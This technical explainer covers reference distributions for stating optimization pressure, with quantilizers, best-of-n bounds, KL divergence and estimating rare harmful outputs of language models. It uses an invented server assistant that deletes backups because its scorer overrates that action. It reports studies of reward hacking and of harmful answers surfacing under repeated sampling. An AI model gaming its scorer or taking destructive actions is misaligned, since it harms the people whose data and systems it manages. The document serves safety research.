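# Choosing an honest reference distribution for stating optimization pressure

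## Why optimization pressure is stated relative to a reference distribution

Optimization pressure is a measure of how far a search or training process has pushed a system's outputs away from a starting distribution, called the reference distribution or base distribution. AI safety researchers use it for systems that choose among many possible outputs using an imperfect score. The amount of pressure they report depends on which reference distribution they choose. For example, a company might train a language model on example answers, then add a scorer that picks the best of many drafts. The resulting system has at least two plausible reference distributions, the model before that training and the model after it, and they give different figures for the pressure.

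Developers need a figure for optimization pressure because a scorer's mistakes matter more in a larger search. Many systems generate several plans, rank them with a scorer, and carry out the top one. The scorer may be a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences, or a world model, which is a network trained to predict what an action will lead to. Both make mistakes, which seldom matter in a search over three plans. But in a search over thousands, some plan probably has a high score only because the scorer is wrong about it, and the system chooses that plan. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid typically exceeds what the item is worth.

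The problem occurs in different kinds of search. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, recalls a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and maximized its score by circling around a single boost instead of finishing the race. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a case from a production system where the search ran over prompts. One rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations that an automated judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), earlier work found that combining several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it.

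How hard a team has searched matters, so people want a number for it. In a post on Goodhart's law (the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target), OpenAI measures the amount of optimization as a statistical distance from the starting distribution. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI's researchers could typically go about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Getting equally far by picking the best of many samples would take around 60,000 samples. A common unit lets people put training and search on one scale, although OpenAI warns that "not all nats are equal."

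### Four actions and their probabilities

In an invented example, an assistant looks after a company's server, the disk is full, and the assistant can take four actions. A world model predicts how many gigabytes each action will free. This prediction is the proxy score, the imperfect number that the search optimizes. The world model does not account for the harm of losing backups, so deleting them, the worst of the four actions, gets the best score.

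| Action | Proxy score | True value | Reference p0 | Best-of-2 | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner what to delete | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Delete temporary files | 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Compress old logs | 60 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Delete the backups | 400 | −10 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation. The column p0 is the assistant's policy in this situation before any search, and it serves as the reference distribution. Best-of-n draws n samples from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With two draws, the assistant asks the owner only if both samples are "ask the owner", which happens a quarter of the time.

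A quantilizer samples actions from the best-scoring fraction q of the reference's probability, in proportion to the reference. Jessica Taylor proposed it as a milder alternative to always taking the top-scoring action. With q = 0.2, the best-scoring fifth of p0 consists of compressing the logs (0.16) and deleting the backups (0.04), and dividing both by 0.2 gives 0.80 and 0.20. If the cutoff falls within an action, Carey's definition gives that action the remaining probability. The main attraction, stated in *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of Taylor's work, is that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference. The announcement adds that the method "depends strongly" on how its designers specify the reference.

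Two quantities compare a policy with its reference. The density ratio of an action is its probability after optimization divided by its probability under the reference. For deleting the backups it is 0.20/0.04 = 5 under the quantilizer and just under 2 under best-of-2. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over the optimized distribution:

KL(p || r) = Σ p(a) · log [ p(a) / r(a) ]

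Both actions that the quantilizer can take have a density ratio of 5, so its KL divergence from p0 is log 5, or 1.61 nats. The KL divergence for best-of-2 is 0.14 nats.

The true-value column shows how more search can be worse than less. The average true value is 2.9 with a single draw from p0 and rises to 3.9 at best-of-3, because the assistant compresses logs more often. It then falls to 1.6 at best-of-10 and −2.1 at best-of-20, where the backups are gone more than half the time. The average proxy score rises throughout. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a family of methods that includes best-of-n and under some regularity conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as the search intensifies. Their abstract calls the rise and fall inevitable, but the theorem also allows the true reward to rise throughout, to fall throughout, or to fall first and then recover. Which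 of these happens depends on where the scorer errs. Wahi gives an extreme case in which the error is harmless. A proxy that overrates every output by the same constant still ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n does no systematic damage however large n becomes. Optimization pressure therefore measures how much a search could have exploited the scorer, and other evidence is needed to show whether it did.

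KL divergence and the largest density ratio can disagree about how risky a policy is. Suppose that training raises the probability of deleting the backups from 0.04 to 0.20 and shrinks the other three actions in proportion. The KL divergence is then only 0.18 nats, about a ninth of the quantilizer's, yet the backups are just as likely to be deleted. Wahi notes more generally that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit already close to the baseline. The largest density ratio is 5 in both cases, which is why the essay *When to use quantilization* states the quantilizer's guarantee in terms of that ratio. KL divergence still has a practical advantage because it is an average, which researchers can estimate from samples. Nobody can check every text a language model might write to find the largest ratio.

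An action that the reference never takes has no finite density ratio, and if the optimized policy takes it, the KL divergence is infinite and none of the guarantees hold. Language models seldom reach this limit literally. Wahi explains that a typical model gives some positive probability to every finite text its settings permit, so the distinction that matters is between actions that a practical number of samples would turn up and actions that it would not. New tools, however, can make new actions possible. If the assistant had no permission to delete anything when someone measured p0, then p0 is the wrong baseline for the assistant that has the permission. Wahi recommends holding the environment and the available actions fixed in any comparison and reporting any change in them as part of the intervention.

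### The same choice in bits, under two references

The practice of measuring optimization against a baseline is older than large language models. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an optimizer's preference ordering and an outcome that it has reached. Add up the baseline probability of all outcomes that rank at least as high as this one, and take minus the logarithm to base two:

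bits(x) = −log2 P( an outcome at least as good as x, under the reference )

The baseline may be a plain count of all possible outcomes. More generally, Yudkowsky describes it as a prior measure that gives the probabilities without optimization, so the number of bits measures how surprising such a good result would be if no optimizer were at work. Without a baseline the formula is undefined, because how small a target is depends on the size of the surrounding space and how probability is distributed over it.

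Suppose the assistant compresses the old logs, and outcomes are ranked by proxy score. Under p0, the probability of doing at least that well is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, or 2.32 bits. Now suppose the company had earlier fine-tuned the assistant (trained it further) on examples of quick and decisive clean-ups, producing a policy p1 with probabilities 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.10 in the order of the table. Under p1, the probability of doing at least as well is 0.50, or one bit. The action, the server and the scorer are the same in both cases, but a company that names p1 as its reference can truthfully report less than half the bits it would have to report against p0.

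Yudkowsky noticed the effect when human competence is the baseline. A person who uses that baseline will see little optimization in a solution that looks obvious to a human, though it may be very hard for a chimpanzee to find. He also observes that programmers only had to build Deep Blue, the chess computer, once, while the machine has to search afresh in every game. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* extends this reasoning to checkers, which seems to require no optimization power now that a program plays it provably correctly. Another commenter objected that having a solution does not show that nobody needed optimization to produce it. This objection is the argument against hidden selection, the optimization that went into making a reference and so does not appear in the stated pressure.

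Other comments there discuss what the measure leaves out. One commenter objected that it ignores the number of trials. A later commenter proposed separating power, which shows in the result, from effort, which depends on the search method, and wanted to reserve the word "pressure" for effort. The literature on reward models, including OpenAI's work, mostly uses "pressure" for the distance from the starting distribution, which may be small even after a search that took a lot of effort. A third comment describes an AI whose only goal is that one coin should not land heads. The AI can score at most about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a vast power plant around the sun to make sure. This example is an argument against ranking outcomes by the goal alone. If a researcher computes KL divergence over whole actions, building the power plant raises the score, because any sensible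 reference distribution gives that action an extremely small probability.

The old measure and the newer one give the same value for the quantilizer. OpenAI notes that if someone draws from the starting distribution until a sample lands in a chosen subset, the KL divergence of the result from the starting distribution is minus the logarithm of the subset's probability. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 does this with the best-scoring fifth, so its KL divergence is 1.61 nats, which equals the 2.32 bits for compressing the logs.

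### Adding up successive stages

Real systems go through several rounds of training and search, so we need a rule for combining the figures from each round. Let p2 be the assistant after a final search that applies a quantilizer with q = 0.5 to the fine-tuned policy p1.

| Action | p0 | p1 | p2 | p1/p0 | p2/p1 | p2/p0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner what to delete | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
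| Delete temporary files | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compress old logs | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Delete the backups | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 2 | 5 |

The policy p2 is identical to the quantilizer in the first table, which drew from the best fifth of p0. A company can correctly say that the assistant picks from the better half of its options if the reference distribution is p1, or from the top fifth if it is p0.

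Each action's overall density ratio is the product of its ratios at the two stages, p2/p0 = (p2/p1) · (p1/p0). If M1 is the largest ratio of the first stage and M2 the largest of the second, no action can have an overall ratio above M1 · M2. In the example, the largest overall ratio equals this bound, 2.5 · 2 = 5, because both stages favoured the same actions. The bound can also be far too high. If the second stage had undone the fine-tuning and restored p0, each stage would have a largest ratio of 2.5 and the bound would be 6.25, but the overall ratio would be 1 for every action.

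KL divergence behaves differently. Taking logarithms of the same identity and averaging over p2 gives

KL(p2 || p0) = KL(p2 || p1) + average under p2 of log(p1/p0)

The last term has the same form as KL(p1 || p0), except that it averages over p2's actions instead of p1's. In the example, KL(p2 || p1) is log 2 = 0.69 nats and KL(p1 || p0) is 0.27 nats. Their sum is 0.97, but the true total is 1.61. KL(p1 || p0) is low because half of p1's probability is on actions that fine-tuning left unchanged or made less likely. The final search keeps only the two actions that fine-tuning made 2.5 times as likely, so the correct second term is log 2.5 = 0.92. Adding separate KL figures can also overstate the total. If the second stage restores p0, each stage has a KL divergence of 0.27 nats, but the total is zero.

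A developer with access to both earlier models can find the correct total by sampling outputs from the final system and computing each output's probability under both models. A firm that builds on somebody else's finished model usually has only the later of the two. If the supplier tells it M1, the largest density ratio of the earlier stage, the firm can still state an upper limit. The average of log(p1/p0) cannot exceed log M1, so the total is at most KL(p2 || p1) + log M1.

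### Two demands on an honest reference

A reference distribution should contain as little hidden selection as possible, and its own probability of harm should be known and small. That probability matters because optimization can multiply it. If the density ratio of the optimized distribution to the reference never exceeds M, the probability of harm after optimization is at most M times the probability under the reference.

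In the example, the harm is the loss of the backups. Measured from p0, the ratio is 5 and the reference's probability of harm is 4%, so the assistant's probability of harm is at most 20%. Measured from p1, the ratio is 2 and the reference's probability of harm is 10%, which again gives at most 20%. Moving the reference to a later stage makes the pressure look smaller without making the assistant any safer, because the later reference is itself more likely to cause the harm. A company that combines the ratio of 2 from its fine-tuned model with the 4% measured before fine-tuning will wrongly announce a limit of 8% for a system that deletes the backups 20% of the time. Anyone who states a pressure should therefore measure the probability of harm under the same reference distribution.

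A reference distribution should hide no selection and still give a useful limit on harm, and either demand is easy to meet alone. If a company uses its finished system as the reference, the pressure is zero and all of the selection is hidden. Random strings of characters hide no selection and almost never spell out a harmful plan. But they almost never spell out a useful plan either, so the density ratio of any readable plan is enormous. Multiplying that ratio by the probability of harm under the reference gives a limit far above 100%, which rules nothing out. To bring the limit below 100%, the reference has to be close to competent behaviour, and anything that close has already gone through some selection.

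The four usual reference distributions differ in how much earlier selection they leave out of the stated pressure and in whether their probability of harm is known to be small. A pretrained model has only learned to predict text, with little training toward anyone's idea of a good answer, so it leaves out relatively little selection. But it has also learned from harmful text, and its probability of harm is not known to be small. A supervised fine-tuned model (SFT model), which Khalaf and colleagues name as the typical reference, has been trained further on chosen example responses. This may well make harm rarer, but the stated pressure omits the effect of choosing those examples. An imitation of human demonstrations is close to the reference that MIRI suggests when it weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them. It can claim the low rate of harm of the trusted people it copies,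 but only so far as the copy is accurate for rare actions too. A certified safe policy has a proof or a statistical test that puts an upper bound on its probability of breaking a stated safety condition, but the search for a policy that could pass may have been long, and the stated pressure does not include it.

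## How selection multiplies rare dangerous actions

All four usual references give some probability to harmful actions, and selection can raise that probability. A quantilizer can multiply it by at most 1/q, and best-of-n by at most n, however inaccurate the scorer is. But the resulting bound depends on the reference's own probability of harm, which testers often cannot measure precisely enough for the bound to be reassuring.

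### The quantilizer's cost bound

Write r(a) for the probability of action a under the reference and p(a) for its probability after selection. Under a quantilizer, an action inside the best-scoring fraction q has probability r(a)/q, an action outside it has probability zero, and an action that falls across the cutoff has something in between. So for every action

p(a) ≤ r(a) / q

Let c(a) be the cost of each action, on any scale where no cost is below zero. If we multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions, we get Taylor's bound:

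Σ p(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ r(a) · c(a)

The left side is the expected cost after selection, and the right side is 1/q times the expected cost under the reference. If c(a) is 1 for harmful actions and 0 for all others, the same inequality bounds the probability of harm. The argument works for every non-negative cost function, so nobody has to know which one applies. It also works when the reference is a set of recorded demonstrations, the version Carey studied.

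Costs must be non-negative because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. This matters when ordinary actions carry large gains and large losses that roughly cancel. Suppose half of the reference's actions gain 100 and the other half lose 99. The average is slightly positive, but a quantilizer with a bad scorer might select only losing actions and lose 99 every time. Taylor's bound permits this because the reference's expected loss, counting gains as zero, is 49.5. MIRI says Taylor found cases where quantilizers behave poorly, including those like this one, where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

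The bound holds with equality when every harmful action scores in the top fraction q, as deleting the backups does in the server example. This worst case is realistic when a harmful shortcut is also an effective way to raise the score. The quantilizer would never delete the backups if the world model had given that action the lowest score, and the probability would stay at about 4% if scores were unrelated to harm. Once the reference's probability of harm reaches q, the bound is 100% and no longer limits the risk.

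Taylor also proved that quantilization is optimal among policies that keep costs low in this sense. Suppose a designer wants expected cost to be at most 1/q times the reference's for every non-negative cost function. One such function assigns a cost to a single action and zero to all others, and for that function the requirement becomes p(a) ≤ r(a)/q. The same holds for every action, so the requirement is equivalent to capping every density ratio at 1/q. To get the highest average score under this cap, the designer gives the best-scoring action its full allowance of r(a)/q, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which produces a quantilizer.

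This optimality concerns the proxy score and assumes the designer knows nothing about which actions are harmful. A designer who knows that compressing old logs is safe can do better. An assistant that always compresses them has a density ratio of 1/0.16 = 6.25, which exceeds the cap of 5, but it never loses the backups.

The bound also helps a designer choose q. Suppose the score overestimates true value by at most k on average under the reference, counting underestimates as zero. The overestimate is then never negative, so the bound applies to it. After quantilization it averages at most k/q, and the average true value is at least the average score minus k/q. For example, if scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 under the reference and the average overestimate is one point, the quantilizer's average score is 100 − 50q and the guaranteed true value is 100 − 50q − 1/q. This guarantee is 49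 with no selection (q = 1), reaches its maximum of about 86 at q = 0.14, and falls just below zero at q = 0.01, when the designer selects the top 1%.

### The same limit for best-of-n

Best-of-n can return a harmful action only if at least one of its n draws is harmful. Let p now stand for the reference's total probability of harm. All n draws are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(harm after selection) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

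The first inequality becomes an equality when harmful actions outscore all others. In the server example, best-of-2 deletes the backups with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, slightly below the simpler limit of 8%.

Best-of-n makes a rare action with a middling score less likely. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact probability of each output when no two outputs have the same score. Let F be the probability that one draw from the reference scores no higher than action a. Then best-of-n picks a with probability F^n − (F − r(a))^n, and for a rare action the density ratio is close to n · F^(n−1). With n = 1,000, the ratio is nearly 1,000 at the very top of the ranking, about 370 at F = 0.999 and only 0.04 at F = 0.99. At this n, a rare harmful action therefore becomes more likely only if it scores in roughly the top 0.7%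 of the reference.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from its reference has a simple upper limit:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the formula by replacing each output with its rank u, the share of the reference's probability that scores below it. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n such ranks has density n · u^(n−1), which is also the density ratio at rank u. The average of log u under this density is −1/n, so the average log ratio is log n − (n − 1)/n.

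Many papers have treated this formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it does not always hold. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives conditions under which it is exact: there are infinitely many possible outputs, each has its own score, and the distribution function of scores under the reference is continuous and strictly increasing. If single outputs have positive probability, each covers a range of ranks, and the true KL divergence is lower than the formula gives. Beirami and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two equally likely outputs. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most pick the better output every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For the server assistant at n = 2, the formula gives 0.19 nats and the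 true value is 0.14.

The formula is usually accurate for long texts, because each possible text has a low probability. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 1,000 and no text more likely than one in a billion, the error is at most 0.002 nats. Short answers, such as a choice among a few tool calls, can each have a much higher probability, and the formula may then be inaccurate.

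### Why a KL figure says little about rare actions

Best-of-1000 has a KL divergence of at most log 1000 − 0.999 = 5.91 nats, and it lifts a one-in-a-million action to at most one in a thousand. Another policy with the same KL divergence can take that action almost half the time. Consider a policy that raises the harmful action from probability p to s and shrinks everything else in proportion. Its KL divergence depends only on these two numbers:

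KL = s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log[(1 − s)/(1 − p)]

With p = 0.000001 and s = 0.478, the first term is 6.25 and the second is −0.34, which add up to 5.91 nats. The policy takes the action 48% of the time, and the density ratio is 478,000. Merging all harmful outputs into one outcome and all harmless outputs into another never increases the KL divergence, so the two-outcome formula gives the maximum probability of a harmful output for any policy with a stated KL divergence.

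| Probability under the reference | Best-of-1000, at most | Any policy at 5.91 nats, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 63% | 90% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 48% |
| One in a billion | 0.0001% | 32% |

When the action becomes a thousand times rarer, the limit for best-of-1000 falls about a thousandfold, but the limit from KL divergence falls only from 48% to 32%. This is because s is at most (KL + log 2)/log(1/p), so the limit falls only in inverse proportion to log(1/p) as the reference gets safer. Even a small KL budget isn't safe, because a policy that takes the one-in-a-million action 1% of the time has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, less than that of best-of-2 in the server example.

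Mroueh extends the best-of-n limit to the Rényi divergences, a family of measures with a setting α. The Rényi divergence equals KL divergence at α = 1, puts more weight on large density ratios as α grows, and approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. At α = 2, it is the logarithm of the average density ratio over the optimized distribution. Mroueh's limit for best-of-1000 is then log(1000²/1999), or 6.21 nats, so the average ratio is at most about 500. By a standard inequality, the probability of harm is at most the square root of 500 · p, which is 2.2% for the one-in-a-million action. This is much tighter than the 48% limit from KL divergence, but still more than twenty times the 0.1% limit for best-of-n. The average ratio is harder to estimate than KL divergence because a few outputs with enormous ratios can dominate it, and a small sample will probably miss them.

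A developer who reports only KL divergence therefore tells readers little about rare harms, even if the reference is very safe. With best-of-n or a quantilizer, an action can become at most n or 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has no such limit built in, but a designer can add one.

### Heavy-tailed scoring errors

A model can also exploit the scorer to a very large extent even when the KL divergence is small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for a high score and penalizes it for KL divergence from a starting model. The paper defines the score as true value plus an error. The outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

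Their construction can be illustrated with a reference whose outputs score above t with probability 1/t². A policy copies the reference 99% of the time and otherwise picks an output that scores above 1,000, which the reference produces once in a million samples. These rare outputs alone add more than 10 points to the average score, and the KL divergence is 0.08 nats. If the threshold is instead a million and the policy picks such outputs once in 100,000 times, they again add more than 10 points, but the KL divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed score, there is a policy with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Since such a policy almost always copies the reference, its true value can remain no better than the reference's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

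The KL divergence hides how much more likely each policy makes the outputs above the threshold, but the density ratio shows it. For those outputs, the ratio is 10,000 in the first case and 10 million in the second. Capping the ratio at 1,000 would rule out both policies. It would also keep the average of any non-negative error to at most 1,000 times its average under the reference distribution, whatever the shape of the error's tail.

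But a cap on the ratio does not make the selection useful. Kwa and colleagues also analyse an optimizer that samples from the reference until the score passes a threshold. This is a quantilizer whose q is the reference's probability of passing. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to the reference's average as the threshold rises. Almost all of the highest-scoring outputs then have large errors. If the error is independent but has a light enough tail, and true value has no upper limit, stronger selection raises average true value without limit.

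Tests by Kwa and colleagues on reward models mostly pointed to light tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal, except for Starling's scores on random sequences, which were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for sequences with very high scores. Adding the best one to Llama's output 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats to raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, and they expect that in practice errors are not independent of true value. Designers can rule out this particular failure by using a bounded reward, but a policy may still make a rare harmful action common, as the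 two-outcome formula shows.

### How many clean samples a bound requires

Testers need an upper limit on p, the probability that an action sampled from the reference is harmful, before they can use either n or 1/q. If they draw N independent samples from the reference, the probability of finding no harmful action is (1 − p)^N. When they find none, the 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, which is close to 3/N for large N.

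With 10,000 clean samples, the limit is 0.0003. If the designer then applies a quantilizer with q = 0.001, the limit rises to 0.3. Passing 10,000 tests without a fault therefore doesn't rule out that the system will cause harm in 30% of cases after selection. Reversing the calculation gives the number of clean samples needed for a final limit of 0.0001.

| Selected fraction q | Required limit on the reference | Clean samples needed |
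|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 300,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 3 million |
| 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 30 million |

A single harmful sample raises the 95% limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N, so the last row would require 47 million samples. The samples must also come from the situations the system will face, and the reviewers must be able to recognize harm. If the reference is an imitation, the test must be run on the imitator, because copying errors can introduce harmful actions.

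Testers could examine the selected outputs instead. About 30,000 clean outputs from the final system would establish the limit of 0.0001 directly, and reviewers would read far fewer texts. But best-of-1000 would still require generating 30 million drafts and, more importantly, the result would apply only to that scorer and that strength of search. A limit on the reference covers every scorer, including any the company has not built yet.

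Experiments on existing models show how much a small test can miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open-weight models. Each model first gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request and counted the requests for which an automated judge found at least one harmful answer.

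| Model | One answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is the share of these requests on which best-of-10,000 would have returned a harmful answer if its scorer had ranked harmful answers first. A realistic scorer might not do that, but the samples for those requests still include harmful answers it could select. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on a single answer but differ by ten percentage points after repeated sampling.

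### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Importance sampling is the most common approach to estimating rare behaviour without collecting millions of samples. It draws from another distribution, in which the behaviour is more common, and corrects each result by its density ratio. In the server example, a tester could draw from the quantilizer, which deletes the backups 20% of the time, and count each deletion as one fifth of an event. The average is 4%, the correct probability under the reference. The method works only if the other distribution gives positive probability to every harmful action that is possible under the reference.

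Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model they are testing. They compare the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to its activations as it writes, which makes harmful answers more likely. To keep the density ratios from becoming too extreme, they also mix the unsafe version with the original and switch back to the original partway through an answer. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. The method could estimate a probability of around one in ten thousand from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time.

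The estimates depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the tested model. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19% for the worst paraphrase. A limit on p for one phrasing therefore does not limit p for the whole topic. The smallest estimates are also the least certain, because 10,000 ordinary samples cannot confirm a probability far below one in ten thousand. The last row of the sample-size table requires a limit of one in ten million.

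Checking such small values takes a much larger computation, which so far has been practical only for tiny models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random inputs led transformers with one, two and four layers to choose a particular next token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true frequencies and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

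Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolate into its tail. One of these methods splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them across samples, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the behaviour, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to work out. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but treating the codes as random gives the probability of that code.

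A failed search can produce an estimate of exactly zero, which stays zero when divided by q. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gives zero for the rarest tokens in Wu and Hilton's setting. They propose a method that reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. If a tenth survive each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone who will multiply the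 estimate by 1/q has good reason to prefer an overestimate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a different gap, between the few requests in a test and the many that arrive after release. For each test request, they measure the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. They take the ten highest probabilities, put them on a scale where extreme values should fall on a straight line, and extend the line to a larger number of requests. In one comparison, they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, their forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The method assumes that the test requests and the later ones come from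 the same distribution.

A tenfold error in p produces a tenfold error in p/q, so these estimates cannot replace the 3/N limit in a guarantee. They are still useful for finding requests where selection would be dangerous and for rejecting an unsuitable reference early. Angell's method requires access to the model's weights, which a firm that rents a model through an interface does not have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses models that testers can only query.

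### Selection repeated over many steps

An assistant may select an action at every step of a long task. If it quantilizes each step separately, the density ratio of a sequence of T actions is the product of T ratios, each at most 1/q. The sequence can therefore become up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the reference. Even choosing from the better half of the options at each step can produce a factor of about one million after 20 steps.

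The full factor applies to harms that depend on a combination of actions. Suppose the company also keeps its backups at a second site, so it loses them only if the assistant deletes both copies in two separate steps. Under the reference, each deletion has a probability of 1% and the two are independent, so both happen once in 10,000 tasks. If q = 0.1 at each step and both deletions rank near the top, each has a probability of 10%, and the company loses its backups once in 100 tasks, which is (1/0.1)² = 100 times as often.

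The probability of harm from a single action grows much more slowly. If a harmful action has a reference probability of at most p in every situation the assistant can reach, the probability that the assistant takes such an action within T steps is at most T · p/q. An average over the reference's usual situations would not justify this bound, because earlier selections may lead the assistant into situations that are rare under the reference. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and the combined harms show how this can happen even when each choice seems acceptable.

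Combined harms require far more testing than single-action harms. With ten steps, q = 0.1 and a desired final limit of 0.0001, p must be at most one in a million for single-action harms, which requires about 3 million clean samples for each situation tested. For combined harms, the reference's probability of the whole harmful sequence must be at most 10^−14, and establishing that by sampling would take about 300 trillion clean runs of the task.

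A designer can avoid the compounding by sampling complete plans from the reference and quantilizing once over them. The factor is then 1/q however many steps a plan contains, and in the two-site example the probability of losing the backups rises to at most one in 1,000. This requires a scorer that can evaluate whole plans before the assistant acts. It also makes the search much weaker, since choosing among the best tenth of plans is far less selective than choosing among the best tenth of actions at every step.

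## The pretrained model as reference

The pretrained model is the earliest checkpoint, or saved version, of a language model that is useful as a reference. Before pretraining, the network's weights are random, and its outputs are little better than random strings. The pretrained model writes coherent text, but no reward model has scored its answers yet. The main argument for using it is that pressure measured from this point includes fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning and any final search.

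Some systems, such as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, go directly from this checkpoint to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers can drop the KL penalty from this recipe. The penalty keeps a model close to the outputs on which a learned reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary when a fixed rule checks the final answer. But without the penalty, training no longer discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, so a developer who wants to know how far it moved has to measure the distance afterwards.

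The pretrained model is a less attractive reference if pretraining has already selected for the proxy score, if the training text makes dangerous actions likely, or if the result depends heavily on the prompt, all of which happen in practice.

### Selection inside pretraining

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares the data collection behind a language model to a camera pointed at the world. The camera includes every step between the world and the training text, such as scraping web pages and filtering them. A model that predicts the text well also reproduces the filter's bias toward some kinds of text.

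A quality filter works like a quantilizer over documents. If it keeps the best-scoring tenth of a web crawl, each document it keeps is ten times as likely in the training text as in the crawl. The filtered text is log 10 = 2.3 nats per document away from the crawl, and a pressure measured from the pretrained model leaves this out. The omission is harmless if the filter only removes spam. But Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, point out that the makers of DCLM, a public web corpus, tuned it heavily on benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. If the later proxy score is accuracy at maths, a model trained on DCLM has already undergone some selection for it.

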